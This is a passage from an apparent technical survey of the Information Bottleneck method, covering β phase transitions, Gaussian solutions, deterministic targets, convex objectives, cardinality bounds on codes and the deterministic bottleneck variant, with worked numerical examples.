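Their last test used CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with about 20% of the labels wrong. The algorithm predicted a threshold of 1.0483, and the lowest β at which a network performed above chance was 1.048. Such a close match should not be expected in general. The published noise rates imply a lower ideal threshold, because vehicles almost never receive animal labels. Taking the four vehicle classes as Ω gives about 1.03 if the classes do not overlap. The networks therefore began to learn at a β slightly above the ideal threshold, and the algorithm overestimated that threshold by about the same amount.

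### Transitions after the first

Once the encoder carries some information, each code has its own threshold for splitting. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (Wu and Fischer, 2020) derives this threshold from the maximal correlation of X and Y among the inputs that receive the code, weighted by how often they receive it. When β exceeds one over the square of this correlation, the code becomes unstable, and splitting it in two can improve the objective. The code with the largest remaining correlation splits first, so each transition adds the strongest relation between X and Y that the representation does not yet capture.

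Wu and Fischer compared this with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combination of X and the linear combination of Y that correlate most strongly, then the next pair, and so on. The bottleneck does something similar with nonlinear functions.

Their smallest test had three equally likely inputs and three classes. The optimal encoder changed at β ≈ 2.07, where one input separated from the other two, and at β ≈ 5.62, where those two separated from each other. The formula predicted both values of β.

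For larger datasets, Wu and Fischer fit a classifier once to estimate p(y|x). They then computed the optimal encoder at a starting β and replaced β with the threshold of the least stable code. After these two steps are repeated a few times, β settles at a transition. Increasing β slightly then moves the search to the next transition, skipping the long range of values in between.

On MNIST, Wu and Fischer used the digits 0 to 3 and gave each digit a different amount of label noise. The algorithm found three transitions. The networks learned the digits in the order 2, 3, 0, 1, from the least noisy to the noisiest. The predicted transitions for digits 3 and 0 closely matched the observed ones. The networks learned digit 1 earlier than predicted, which Wu and Fischer thought might come from the variational approximation.

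They then trained 251 networks on CIFAR10 with noisy labels, at values of β from 1 to 6 in steps of 0.02. They started each run at β = 100 and lowered β to its target during training, because networks that start at a low β can fail to learn. As the target β increased, the curves for I(X;T) and I(T;Y) changed slope abruptly at several points, and accuracy jumped. The algorithm predicted nine transitions, and several matched visible ones. It accurately predicted where learning starts, and it predicted no transitions between β = 1.21 and β = 1.61, where I(X;T) and I(T;Y) rose smoothly. It appeared to miss some later transitions. Accuracy also fell slightly just before β = 2, so raising β does not always improve accuracy, even when it increases the information.

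The noise rates suggest the order in which the jumps on CIFAR10 should separate the classes. Vehicles and animals should separate first, because they are rarely mislabeled as each other. Cats and dogs should separate last, because about a quarter of each group carries the other label. If a code contains only cats and dogs in equal numbers, they should separate at β ≈ 4.8 according to the formula.

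Wu and Fischer conjectured that there are at most C − 1 transitions with C classes, which fits the nine on CIFAR10. Their reasoning applies to unstable codes, but the number of codes can also grow in other ways. The six-input example has two classes but goes through two changes, at β ≈ 2.34 and β ≈ 4.3. At the second change, a new code appears without either existing code splitting. It starts with almost no inputs and predicts a probability of 0.5, midway between the other two. The splitting test would not detect an instability in the two-code encoder until β ≈ 4.6. The number of codes must eventually reach the number of cells in S, which can be far larger than the number of classes.

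According to *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020), the usual iterative algorithm also slows down near a transition. For a binary Y, the time to converge grows in proportion to 1/(1 − βλ), where λ is an eigenvalue that measures the remaining relation between X and Y. At the constant encoder in the six-input example, λ is 0.427, so 1/(1 − βλ) is about 7 at β = 2 and about 54 at β = 2.3.

### The Gaussian solution

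If X and Y are jointly Gaussian vectors, every transition has a formula. In *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005) showed that the optimal representation is a linear function of X plus Gaussian noise, and that it uses the directions found by canonical correlation analysis. Let ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … be the correlations of the successive pairs of directions in X and Y.

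In these coordinates the problem separates into one-dimensional problems. For a direction with correlation ρ, let a be the strength of the signal in T relative to the noise. Then

I(X;T) = ½ log(1 + a),

I(T;Y) = ½ log[(1 + a) / (1 + (1 − ρ²)a)].

Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

a = (βρ² − 1)/(1 − ρ²)

if βρ² is greater than 1. Otherwise the best choice is a = 0, and T ignores that direction. Each direction therefore switches on at β = 1/ρ², and the directions enter in order of their correlations.

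Chechik and colleagues plotted an example with a two-dimensional X and a one-dimensional Y, in which ρ² is 0.05 and the threshold for β is 20. At β = 15 the objective has a single minimum, at zero. At β = 100 it has two equally good minima that differ only in the sign of T.

Suppose instead there are two directions with correlations 0.9 and 0.5. T starts to include the first at β ≈ 1.23 and the second at β = 4. At β = 10 their strengths are 37.4 and 2, and T keeps about 1.25 of the 1.41 bits that X has about Y. The number of dimensions in T increases in whole steps, but each new direction starts at zero strength, so the information T keeps increases continuously. Chechik and colleagues described β as setting a kind of "continuous rank".

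The formula for a also shows how the representation uses extra information. It can be rewritten as

1 + a = (β − 1) ρ²/(1 − ρ²),

so an increase in β multiplies 1 + a by the same factor in every active direction. All active directions gain the same number of bits, whatever their correlations. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) gives the geometric version for two dimensions. Given T, the remaining uncertainty about X forms an ellipse. Below the second threshold, more information narrows the ellipse along one axis only. Above it, the ellipse shrinks along both axes and keeps its shape.

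The minimal sufficient statistic here is the average of Y given X. Armstrong used his reduction to show that T never needs more dimensions than this average has. T has all of these dimensions once β passes the largest threshold, which is finite, and increasing β further only improves their precision. T must still contain noise at every finite β, because an exact copy of a continuous statistic would require infinitely many bits.

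Ngampruetikorn and Schwab (2023), in *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, replaced mutual information with measures based on the Rényi and Jeffreys divergences and found similar transitions in an exact solution. *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* covers heavy-tailed variables, which take extreme values much more often than Gaussian ones. The input is Y plus independent noise, and the encoder is linear with noise from the same heavy-tailed family. This encoder starts to retain information when the trade-off parameter reaches ρ^(−α), where ρ is here the scale of Y divided by the scale of X, and α is below 2 for heavy tails and equal to 2 for Gaussians. Above this point, such encoders are strictly worse than the best encoder unless α = 2, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the collapse threshold for heavy-tailed data.

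### Reading a sweep

Sweeping β over many values shows the order in which distinctions appear and how large β must be for each one, whereas a single run shows only one compromise between compression and prediction. If the sweep uses the true distribution, Armstrong's reduction implies that every change reflects a difference between cells.

A wide gap between transitions can show how many groups describe a problem well. Suppose that four equally likely inputs give Y = 1 with probabilities 0.90, 0.88, 0.12 and 0.10. Each input is its own cell, so S has four values. The first transition, at β ≈ 1.6, separates the two high probabilities from the two low ones. The next comes at β ≈ 980, when the codes begin to distinguish 0.90 from 0.88 and 0.12 from 0.10. Two groups therefore describe this problem well over a wide range of β. Merging the inputs within each group loses less than 0.001 bits of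 information about Y and reduces the entropy of the summary from 2 bits to 1. Recovering the exact minimal sufficient statistic requires β above about 980, but a much smaller β is better for a short description. When p(y|x) is estimated from limited data, late transitions may also reflect estimation errors.

The number and positions of the transitions depend on the dataset, so a β that works well for one problem can fail for another. The threshold is exactly 1 when the input fully determines a class label. It is about 2.3 in the six-input example, 2.8 for balanced labels with 20% flips, 20 in the plotted Gaussian case and 500 for labels that are almost random. A β of 10 therefore separates all three cells in the six-input example but gives a constant in the Gaussian case. These differences reflect how strongly X predicts Y. They do not come from the choice of units, because β is a ratio of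 bits to bits.

The thresholds within one dataset can be just as far apart. If a code contains equal numbers of inputs with probabilities 0.50 and 0.55, it splits only at β ≈ 400, whereas inputs with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 separate at about 1.6. When two distinctions involve equally common inputs, no value of β keeps the weaker one while discarding the stronger. Someone who cares about the weaker distinction, such as a rare side effect of a drug, has to choose a different target Y or accept a representation that also contains the stronger ones.

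Sweeping β with neural networks takes a lot of computation, since each value normally needs its own training run. Tavakoli and Bose built on the Gaussian case, where β changes the strengths of the directions but not the directions themselves. They trained one image network without compression, froze it, and trained a small compressor and decoder for each of eight values of β. On four image datasets, this took about 7.7 times fewer arithmetic operations than training a full network for each value, and about half the running time. Average accuracy was 65.6%, against 57.3% for the retrained networks. Most of the difference came from strong compression, where the retrained networks collapsed. When compression was weak, the frozen network gave better-calibrated predictions, but the retrained networks reached a lower value of the training objective on the test images when the four datasets were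 pooled.

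## Targets fully determined by the input

In many classification problems each input has one correct label, so Y is a function of X. In the six-input example, by contrast, even the most predictable inputs gave Y = 1 only 90% of the time. When Y is a function of X, the Information Bottleneck recovers the minimal sufficient statistic very easily, but sweeping β finds almost no other representations.

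Even a noisy problem can have a training set in which the input fully determines the target. If no input occurs twice in the set, each input has only one recorded label, right or wrong, so the p(y|x) computed from the set is always 0 or 1. According to Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, most real classification datasets are of this kind.

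### The information curve is a straight line

I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;T), and it cannot exceed H(Y). With I(X;T) limited to R, it is therefore at most min(R, H(Y)).

An encoder that outputs the correct label with probability α and a blank code otherwise reaches this limit. The blank is equally likely for every input, so I(T;Y) = α H(Y). The encoder uses X only to look up the label, so I(X;T) is also α H(Y). As α goes from 0 to 1, these encoders cover the line from the origin to the corner where both quantities equal H(Y). The information curve is flat after that, so it is exactly min(R, H(Y)).

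Two inputs give the same distribution over Y exactly when they have the same label, so the cells are the classes and S is the label itself. This also explains why the curve is so steep. Domb splits the entropy of S into two parts,

H(S) = I(X;Y) + H(S|Y),

and shows that the curve rises along the diagonal all the way to I(X;Y) only if the second part is zero, which means that Y determines S. Y itself can still be random. Suppose that inputs in one cell give Y = 1 or 2 with equal probability, and inputs in another give 3 or 4. Nobody can predict Y exactly, but its value always reveals the cell, so the line is just as straight. (Curves for some other noisy targets, such as those from a Hamming channel, also have straight pieces.)

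### Everything changes at β = 1

As with any target, a constant encoder is best when β is below 1. If β is above 1, every encoder satisfies

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β) I(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β) H(Y),

and T = Y achieves the last value. No encoder can do as well unless both of its informations equal H(Y), so the label is the only solution apart from duplicate codes. Armstrong obtained the same result as a corollary of the averaging argument: the problem reduces to one in which the input is the label itself.

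At β = 1 the objective is I(X;T) − I(T;Y), which equals I(X;T|Y), the information T has about X beyond what the label provides. This is zero for any encoder that depends on X only through the label. A constant representation, the label itself, the label randomly replaced by a blank symbol, and any merging of classes are therefore equally good.

For example, suppose the six inputs stay the same but Y is the name of the cell, so that H(Y) is 1.585 bits. An encoder that merges two of the cells keeps 0.918 bits about both X and Y. At β = 1.1, the constant encoder scores 0, the merged encoder −0.092 and the encoder that outputs the label −0.159. At β = 0.9, the scores are 0, 0.092 and 0.159. All three tie at β = 1, where the order reverses, so the merged encoder is never the only one with the highest score.

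The same result follows from the slope of the curve. The solution for a given β lies where the slope passes 1/β, and here the slope drops from 1 straight to 0 at the corner, so every β between 1 and infinity leads to the same point. Kolchinsky and colleagues note that this is good for anyone who wants the minimal sufficient statistic, because the result does not depend on the choice of β.

### A sweep on handwritten digits

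Kolchinsky and colleagues tested this on MNIST. Their network passed each image through two layers of 800 units to a two-unit bottleneck with added Gaussian noise, then through another layer of 800 units to predict the digit. They trained 20 networks at each β and kept the one with the best objective value.

The sweep produced three kinds of solution. With no weight on compression, T contained nearly all of the ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats of information about the digit, and about 8 nats about the image. Once compression had any weight, I(X;T) fell to about 2.3 nats, and the activity formed ten compact clusters, one per digit. With more weight, all the activity collapsed into a single cluster.

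The collapse came at β ≈ 2.2, although in theory it should occur at 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues attributed the difference to practical details of the optimisation. So a β slightly above 1 avoids the collapse in theory but can still fail in a real network.

The newer estimator in *Neural Estimation of the Information Bottleneck Based on a Mapping Approach* (2025) has the same limitation. Its points for MNIST lie almost exactly on the theoretical curve, but they cluster near the corner because the method holds β fixed.

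### Optimal codes that say little about the input

The encoder that outputs the label or a blank is optimal, but it compresses only by discarding the input some of the time. Kolchinsky and colleagues call such solutions uninteresting. The objective also doesn't favor grouping similar classes at intermediate points on the curve. If the classes in a set of photographs are equally common, grouping border collies with teapots gives the same I(X;T) and I(T;Y) as grouping them with golden retrievers.

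Label smoothing, a common training technique, produces solutions along the same line. It trains a classifier on a mixture of the correct label and a uniform distribution over all classes. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) treats a class drawn from the network's output probabilities as T, and proves that stronger smoothing moves T from the corner toward the origin. This happens because a flexible enough network outputs the smoothed label, which depends on the input only through its class. Networks trained on CIFAR10 and on a set of flower photographs followed the line for ten strengths of smoothing. Label smoothing is useful in practice, so a solution that is trivial in this sense can still help with training.

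### Layers of an accurate classifier

Each layer of a network is computed from the one before, so later layers cannot have more information about X or Y than earlier ones. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby suggested that training spreads the layers along a trade-off, with later layers compressing X more but predicting Y less well. They showed this on an artificial task with noisy labels.

Kolchinsky and colleagues pointed out that when a network classifies every input correctly, all its layers predict Y equally well. The network computes its prediction from the last layer, so if the prediction always equals Y, the last layer determines Y, and so does every layer before it. Every layer T therefore has I(T;Y) = H(Y), though layers can still differ in how much they compress the input.

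Fano's inequality, which bounds the remaining uncertainty by the error rate, extends this to networks that make a few mistakes. With ten classes and a 1% error rate, every layer must keep all but about 0.11 of the 3.32 bits of label information. This rules out compression that substantially reduces predictive information, but it does not show whether training compresses the later layers.

### Squaring the compression term

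Kolchinsky and colleagues proposed a different objective for exploring the line, which in the convention used here is

I(X;T)² − β I(T;Y).

On the line, the representation has the same amount of information r about X and Y, so the squared objective is r² − βr, which is smallest at r = β/2. Each β from 0 to 2H(Y) therefore gives a different point, and any larger β gives the label. The original objective changes by the same amount with each extra bit, so its minimum is at one end of the line, with either no bits or all of them. Squaring makes the penalty for each extra bit about X larger than for the one before, so the minimum can fall between the ends. The same reasoning applies to curved information curves, because along them an extra bit about X never adds more information about Y than the one before.

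On MNIST the squared objective did produce intermediate solutions:

| β for the squared objective | Predicted I(X;T) in nats | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

The networks compressed more than the theory predicts. In theory, each of the ten digits has its own cluster at β = 5 too. In the run with three clusters, one contained only 1s, another only 7s, and the third the other eight digits. Other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently.

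Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, showed that the square is one choice among many. Any function u that increases and is strictly convex, meaning that its slope keeps rising, will do. The solution is the point where

u′(r) = β × (slope of the information curve at r).

The left side of the equation increases with r and the right side does not, so they are equal for at most one value of r. When the input determines the label, the slope is 1, and the equation gives the exact β for any desired compression. For example, if u(r) = exp(ηr), then r = ln(β/η)/η.

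If u is nearly linear, the original problem returns. If it grows very fast, many values of β lead to almost the same r. Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues used this second effect to aim for a chosen amount of compression, with u(r) = exp(200(r − r*)), where r* is the target. For r* = 2 bits on MNIST, the theory gives 1.974 bits at β = 1 and 1.963 bits at β = 1/8, so a single training run should land near the target whatever the exact β, and their networks did.

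They also found that I(X;T) stayed flat over ranges of β and then jumped, and that its value on each plateau matched the number of clusters. They could not explain the jumps. The jumps may occur partly because these networks tend to form hard clusters, and ten classes can be grouped in only a limited number of ways.

Applying a convex function to I(X;T) controls how much information T keeps, but not which information. Encoders with the same I(X;T) and I(T;Y) still get the same score, including the one that randomly outputs a blank. Replacing I(X;T) with the entropy H(T) excludes that encoder, because random blanks add entropy without helping prediction, but groupings with equal entropy still tie. Squaring I(X;T) also makes the meaning of β depend on units, because β = 2 corresponds to keeping one nat if the calculation is in nats and one bit if it is in bits. The original objective is better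 for recovering S itself, since it needs only β > 1, while the squared version needs β ≥ 2H(Y).

### A little label noise

With a little label noise, the jump at β = 1 becomes a steep but continuous rise. The simplest case has two equally likely cells and a binary label that flips with a fixed probability. *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (2026) lists this case, and labels fully determined by the input, among the few problems whose information curve has an exact formula. The table gives I(X;T) in bits for the optimal encoder.

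| β | No flips | 1% flips | 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

At 1% flips, a sweep over β can find intermediate solutions, but nearly all of them lie between β = 1.04 and β = 1.5, so a sweep in steps of 1 would miss them. At 10%, the range of β that gives intermediate solutions is wide enough to explore, and S still has 1 bit of entropy but only 0.53 bits of information about Y.

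Kolchinsky and colleagues proved more generally that if a small fraction of labels departs from a fixed rule, the best encoder at any fixed β above 1 stays close to the corner. With ten classes, 0.05% wrong labels and β = 2, their bound places I(X;T) within about 0.09 bits of H(Y). The bound loosens quickly, to 0.73 bits at 0.5% wrong labels.

Noise also makes some simple solutions suboptimal. In the CIFAR-10H dataset, several people labelled each of 10,000 photographs and sometimes disagreed. Kudo found encoders that did better than label smoothing on this dataset, and attributes this to uniform smoothing ignoring which classes resemble each other.

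*Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) reports that a variational bottleneck network lost accuracy on photographs as label noise increased, and that training could collapse when the noise was extreme. The value of β below which collapse occurs rises with noise, so a β that worked on clean labels may be too small for noisy ones. Unstable training could also explain the collapse.

### Choosing the target when reading a network

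If a researcher applies the method to a classifier's training set, with the labels as Y, the exact answer for every β above 1 is the list of labels, which the researcher already had. This answer is correct, but increasing β will not uncover structure within the classes, because S contains none.

If the labels are noisy, the answer can even be misleading. In Nikolaou's task with 16 irrelevant bits, S has only four values, but a sample of 4,096 examples contains almost no repeated inputs, so the exact method would return the recorded labels, of which about 15% are wrong. One way to avoid this is to first estimate p(y|x) with a classifier that generalises across similar inputs, as Wu and colleagues did.

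Changing the target Y does more than changing β, but not every new target helps. A network's full vector of output probabilities is more detailed than the label, but an ordinary network computes it deterministically from X, so the minimal sufficient statistic S is that vector. A better target is a single class drawn at random according to those probabilities. S then groups inputs that receive identical probabilities, and sweeping β shows which groups have very similar predictions. For example, cats and dogs might stay merged until β is large, while cats and trucks separate at a smaller β. Labels from several people, as in CIFAR-10H, give similar information about human judgements.

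The choice of T also matters, because a network's hidden layers can be uncompressed even when its output is compressed. Kudo trained networks to classify photographs with handwritten digits pasted over them, then trained a second classifier to identify the digit from the last hidden layer. Label smoothing removed much of the digit information from that layer. More of it remained with ordinary training, even though the digit was irrelevant to the label and the output could only name a class.

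## How many codes are needed, and what a cap does

A classifier's output is a representation with a limited number of codes, because it can only be one of a fixed list of classes. Programs that solve the bottleneck problem usually have a limit too, because the user has to choose the number of codes in advance. No value of β recovers the minimal sufficient statistic S if there are too few codes, and the solution may contain several codes that mean the same thing if there are too many.

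### Upper bounds

A bound on the number of useful codes comes from counting equations. Each code t has a probability p(t) and a distribution p(x|t) over the inputs that could have produced it. These distributions must average to the true p(x), and both informations are averages over the codes as well:

I(X;T) = Σ p(t) D(p(x|t)‖p(x)),

I(T;Y) = Σ p(t) D(p(y|t)‖p(y)).

With every p(x|t) held fixed, the probabilities p(t) must satisfy one linear equation for each input, |X| in total. If there are more than |X| codes, some shift of probability between them satisfies all the equations, and so does the opposite shift. The objective I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) changes linearly during such a shift, so at least one of the two directions does not raise it. Continuing in that direction eventually brings some code's probability to zero. Repeating this leaves at most |X| codes without raising the objective.

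For a point on the information curve, I(X;T) must also stay the same, which adds one equation. The bound on the number of codes is then |X| + 1, as Hans Witsenhausen and Aaron Wyner showed in 1975. *Mutual Information Constrained Chernoff Bottleneck* uses the same counting argument for its own measure of prediction.

Both bounds become much smaller when many inputs share a prediction. By Armstrong's reduction, an encoder can use S instead of X, so a problem with K cells needs at most K + 1 codes for any point on the curve and at most K for the β objective. For the six-input example, these limits are four and three. Nikolaou's task has 524,288 possible inputs but only four cells, so five codes are enough for any point on its curve.

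### Why the curve can need an extra code

It was long unclear whether the extra code was ever necessary. Asoodeh and Calmon (2020), in *Bottleneck Problems*, offered a proof that |X| codes suffice for the whole curve. Tang and Chen (2026), in *On the Cardinality of Optimal Representations in the Binary-Source Information Bottleneck*, trace the claim to a 2003 paper by Ran Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues.

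Asoodeh and Calmon showed that |X| codes suffice at the extreme points of the region of achievable trade-offs. They then reached the remaining points by time-sharing, using one encoder for part of a long sequence of inputs and another for the rest. The sender and receiver can agree on this schedule in advance. A representation of a single input has no schedule, so its codes must also indicate which encoder produced them, and the two encoders together may need more than |X| codes.

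Benger, Asoodeh and Chen (2023), in *The Cardinality Bound on the Information Bottleneck Representations is Tight*, corrected the result with a counterexample. They traced the error to confusing the β objective with the curve. At every β, some optimal encoder has at most |X| codes. But all the points on a straight segment of the curve are optimal for the same β, and |X| codes may reach only some of them.

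Their counterexample has n equally likely inputs, with n at least 3. Y usually equals X, and otherwise it is equally likely to be any of the other n − 1 values. Information theorists call this a Hamming channel. For example, there might be ten inputs, with Y equal to X 82% of the time.

A code t supplies log n − H(X|T=t) of information about X and log n − H(Y|T=t) about Y. Averaging these amounts over the codes gives I(X;T) and I(T;Y). An earlier theorem by Witsenhausen shows that the code that supplies the most information about Y for a given amount about X raises the probability of one input and leaves all the others equally likely.

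The efficiency of such a code depends on how much it raises that input's probability. In the example, a code that barely raises it supplies 0.64 bits about Y for each bit about X. The most efficient code raises the probability from 10% to about 53% and supplies 0.68 bits about Y per bit about X, with about 0.82 bits about X in total. A code that identifies the input with certainty supplies 0.62 bits about Y per bit about X.

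Suppose T may keep only 0.41 bits about X. Codes that each supply 0.41 bits are less efficient than codes that supply 0.82, so the best encoder gives a blank code to a random half of the inputs and uses the 0.82-bit codes for the other half. Mixtures like this make the curve straight from the origin to 0.82 bits.

Benger and colleagues proved that every optimal encoder on this piece has a blank code, and that each of its other codes raises the probability of a single input. Because the inputs are equally likely, each input's probability must average to 1/n over the codes. It is exactly 1/n under the blank code and lower under a code that raises some other input, so every input needs its own code to bring the average back up. The encoder therefore needs n codes in addition to the blank one.

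In the example, T needs ten codes if it keeps at least 0.82 bits about X, eleven if it keeps less than that but more than zero, and one if it keeps nothing. Stronger compression can therefore require more codes, even though they carry less information in total.

Minimizing the β objective never requires the eleventh code. The whole straight segment corresponds to β ≈ 1.47, where the constant encoder and the ten-code encoder have equal scores. The constant encoder remains a local minimum until β ≈ 1.56, so a solver that makes only small adjustments may stay there after the ten-code encoder has become better.

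When the input determines the label, the curve is straight, but one code per class is enough to cover it, with no extra code. The encoder outputs the label but sometimes replaces it with a randomly drawn one, and varying how often it does so covers the whole line.

Tang and Chen settled the remaining case by proving that two codes are always enough when the input has only two values. Each code corresponds to a single number, the probability that X = 1 given the code, and all the codes of an optimal encoder must minimise the same function of that number. Tang and Chen proved that this function has at most two minima unless it is constant, in which case a suitable pair of codes also works. Combined with Armstrong's reduction, their theorem means that a problem with two cells never needs more than two codes, however many inputs it has. Nobody has determined which problems with three or more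 inputs need the extra code.

### Recovering S exactly or approximately

Recovering S requires exactly one code per cell. Domb proved that an encoder that loses no information about Y cannot assign the same code to two cells, and S itself uses only one code per cell.

The number of cells is the number of distinct distributions p(y|x), which is easy to count in some datasets. *An Alphabet-Size Bound for the Information Bottleneck Function* (Hirche and Winter, 2020) gives several cases. When each object has one label, there is one cell per label, and each object that appears with different labels adds at most one more. When objects have tags from a list of ten, there are 45 possible cells if every object has exactly two tags, and 1,024 if any set of tags is possible.

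In general, the number of values of Y does not limit the number of cells, since a million inputs can have a million different probabilities that Y = 1. But many of these probabilities must be close together, so merging inputs with similar predictions should lose little information about Y. Hirche and Winter turned this idea into a bound that does not depend on the number of inputs.

They start from a list of N distributions over Y such that every possible distribution is within ε of some member of the list. The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A list of this kind exists with

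N ≤ (2/ε)^|Y|.

Take an optimal encoder and merge all codes whose predictions lie near the same member of the list. Merging cannot increase I(X;T), so the new encoder still respects the limit on compression. At every point of the curve, the information it loses about Y is at most

δ = ε′ log|Y| + (1 + ε′) h(ε′/(1 + ε′)), with ε′ = 2ε,

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

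With two labels and ε = 0.01, the formulas give 40,000 codes and a loss of at most 0.16 bits. With ten labels and the same ε, they give about 10²³ codes and a loss of at most 0.21 bits. The bound is useful mainly because it shows that a number of codes independent of |X| is enough to guarantee a given loss. Asoodeh and Calmon rewrote the guaranteed loss in terms of the number of codes, N, and found that it shrinks roughly as N^(−1/|Y|). So with ten labels, halving it takes about a thousand times as many codes.

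For a target with two values, far fewer codes are enough. If we divide the probabilities from 0 to 1 into 50 intervals of width 0.02 and merge all codes whose predictions fall in the same interval, we lose at most about 0.011 bits of information about the target. The loss is largest in the intervals next to 0 and 1, where small differences in probability matter most. So 50 codes come within that amount of the best possible encoder at every point of the curve, whatever the number of inputs.

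### Too few codes

If the cap is lower than the number of cells, the encoder has to merge some of them. In the six-input example with two codes, the best encoder keeps 0.256 of the 0.354 bits. Random assignments cannot improve on this, because I(T;Y) is a convex function of the encoder, so a deterministic encoder attains its maximum. Raising β cannot recover the lost information either, because two codes are too few to represent S.

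Two encoders reach 0.256 bits. One merges the middle cell with the 0.9 cell, and the other merges it with the 0.1 cell. They also have the same I(X;T), so the objective has the same value for both, and the result depends on where the solver started. Someone who ran the solver once might conclude that the inputs with probability 0.5 resemble those with probability 0.1. A small error in the data could also determine which merge is chosen. If the estimated probability for the middle cell were 0.52, merging it with the 0.9 cell would be better by about 0.016 bits.

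With a cap of two codes, the best way to encode the middle cell also depends on β. Merging it into one code is better than splitting it at random between the two at β = 10, but worse at β = 5.

Asoodeh and Calmon show that the best hard encoder with N codes always keeps at least a fraction (N − 1)/|X| of the information about Y. The number of cells can replace |X|, the number of inputs, so in the example the best two-code encoder must keep at least a third, and it keeps 72%.

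A cap can also make a sweep over β misleading, because I(T;Y) levels off either when it reaches I(X;Y) or when there are too few codes for it to rise further. If I(X;Y) is unknown, one can repeat the sweep with more codes and check whether the plateau rises.

### Spare codes

A generous cap, by contrast, lets the solver use redundant codes. Suppose the solver for the six-input example has four codes, and two of them represent the 0.9 cell. If x₁ and x₂ each receive either code with equal probability, the extra code changes neither I(X;T) nor I(T;Y), as in the earlier averaging example.

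If instead x₁ always receives one code and x₂ the other, T also identifies the input within that cell. This adds 1 bit in the third of cases where the cell occurs, so I(X;T) rises by 1/3 of a bit. I(T;Y) does not change, so the objective is worse by 1/3 of a bit at every β. With partial separation, where x₁ receives the first code 75% of the time and x₂ 25% of the time, I(X;T) rises by only about 0.06 bits.

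An exact solution may therefore contain random duplicates. The number of codes in use doesn't show whether duplicates are random or how many distinctions the encoder makes. The effective cardinality is 3 in all of these cases. Merging codes with equal predictions leaves I(T;Y) unchanged. It also leaves I(X;T) unchanged if the duplicates were random. If I(X;T) falls, the encoder had been separating inputs within a cell.

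Computed predictions are rarely exactly equal, so counting the distinct ones requires a tolerance. In the earlier problem with probabilities of 0.90, 0.88, 0.12 and 0.10, a tolerance of 0.03 would give an effective cardinality of 2 even for an encoder that had found all four cells. The tolerance is harder to choose when the predictions are estimated from limited data, because noise gives inputs in the same cell slightly different predictions.

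Duplicate codes also make transitions harder to find. Agmon (2023), in *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation*, notes that the objective stays constant along whole families of encoders. Researchers often look for a transition by finding a direction in which the objective is flat. Moving probability between two duplicate codes is one such direction, so the test can indicate a transition where there is none. Agmon avoids this by removing the redundant coordinates first.

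### The deterministic bottleneck

Another way to avoid duplicates is to change the penalty. Strouse and Schwab, in *The Deterministic Information Bottleneck*, replaced I(X;T) with the entropy of T and minimised

H(T) − β I(T;Y).

The two penalties differ by H(T|X), the randomness in the assignment of codes:

H(T) = I(X;T) + H(T|X).

The original objective does not count this randomness, so duplicate codes add no penalty. With H(T), splitting the 0.9 cell between two codes adds 1/3 of a bit to the penalty even when the split is random. Strouse and Schwab argued that H(T) is the better measure when the concern is the resources needed to store a representation, such as the number of neurons or clusters. I(X;T) measures the resources needed to communicate it.

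To solve the new problem, they considered a family of objectives H(T) − α H(T|X) − β I(T;Y), which includes the original one at α = 1, and let α go to zero. In that limit each input goes with certainty to the code that has the largest value of

ln p(t) − β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)).

The divergence term favours codes whose predictions are close to the input's, as in the original method. The first term favours codes that already have many inputs, which Strouse and Schwab call a "rich-get-richer" scheme. If one code holds 90% of the inputs and another holds 10%, an input joins the smaller code at β = 10 only if that code's divergence is lower by at least 0.22 nats. A code that loses all its inputs never gets any back, so the number of codes in use never rises as the algorithm runs.

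Strouse and Schwab noted that the limit of the solutions need not solve the limiting problem, although they thought it would be surprising if it did not. Some hard encoder is always optimal. H(T) is a concave function of the encoder, and I(T;Y), which the objective subtracts, is a convex one, so the objective is concave. A concave function on the set of encoders has a minimum at one of the set's corners, and the corners are the hard encoders.

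The deterministic version is better for finding S because its solution is exactly S once β is large enough, whereas the original method only approaches S as β grows. In the six-input example, the constant encoder is best up to β ≈ 3.6, the two mergers tie for best from there to β ≈ 6.8, and S is best above that. Any finite problem has such a threshold, because there are finitely many hard encoders and S scores better than each of the others once β is large enough. The deterministic version does worse at intermediate β, where it merges the middle cell arbitrarily, even without a cap. The original method spreads that cell evenly over the two codes at β = 3 and β = 4.

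Strouse and Schwab compared the two methods on randomly generated joint distributions. The case they illustrated had 1,024 inputs, 1,024 values of Y and 256 codes. The two methods did almost equally well on the original objective, but the deterministic method did far better on the new one, especially at small β. When started from random assignments, the original method tended at small β to spread every input evenly over all the codes, which gives the lowest possible I(X;T), zero, but the highest possible H(T). Starting it with most of the probability on one code narrowed the gap between the methods but did not close it.

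The deterministic method was also faster, with a mean fitting time of 6 minutes compared with 171. Strouse and Schwab cautioned that the speed advantage might depend on the data and the stopping rule, and that they had not yet tested real data. The experiments also provide little evidence about recovering S, because random distributions of this kind almost never give two inputs the same prediction. Every input was therefore its own cell, and 256 codes could not represent 1,024 cells.

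They remark that at large β the original method trivially puts every data point in its own cluster, which is true of such data but not in general.

### What the hard encoder gives up

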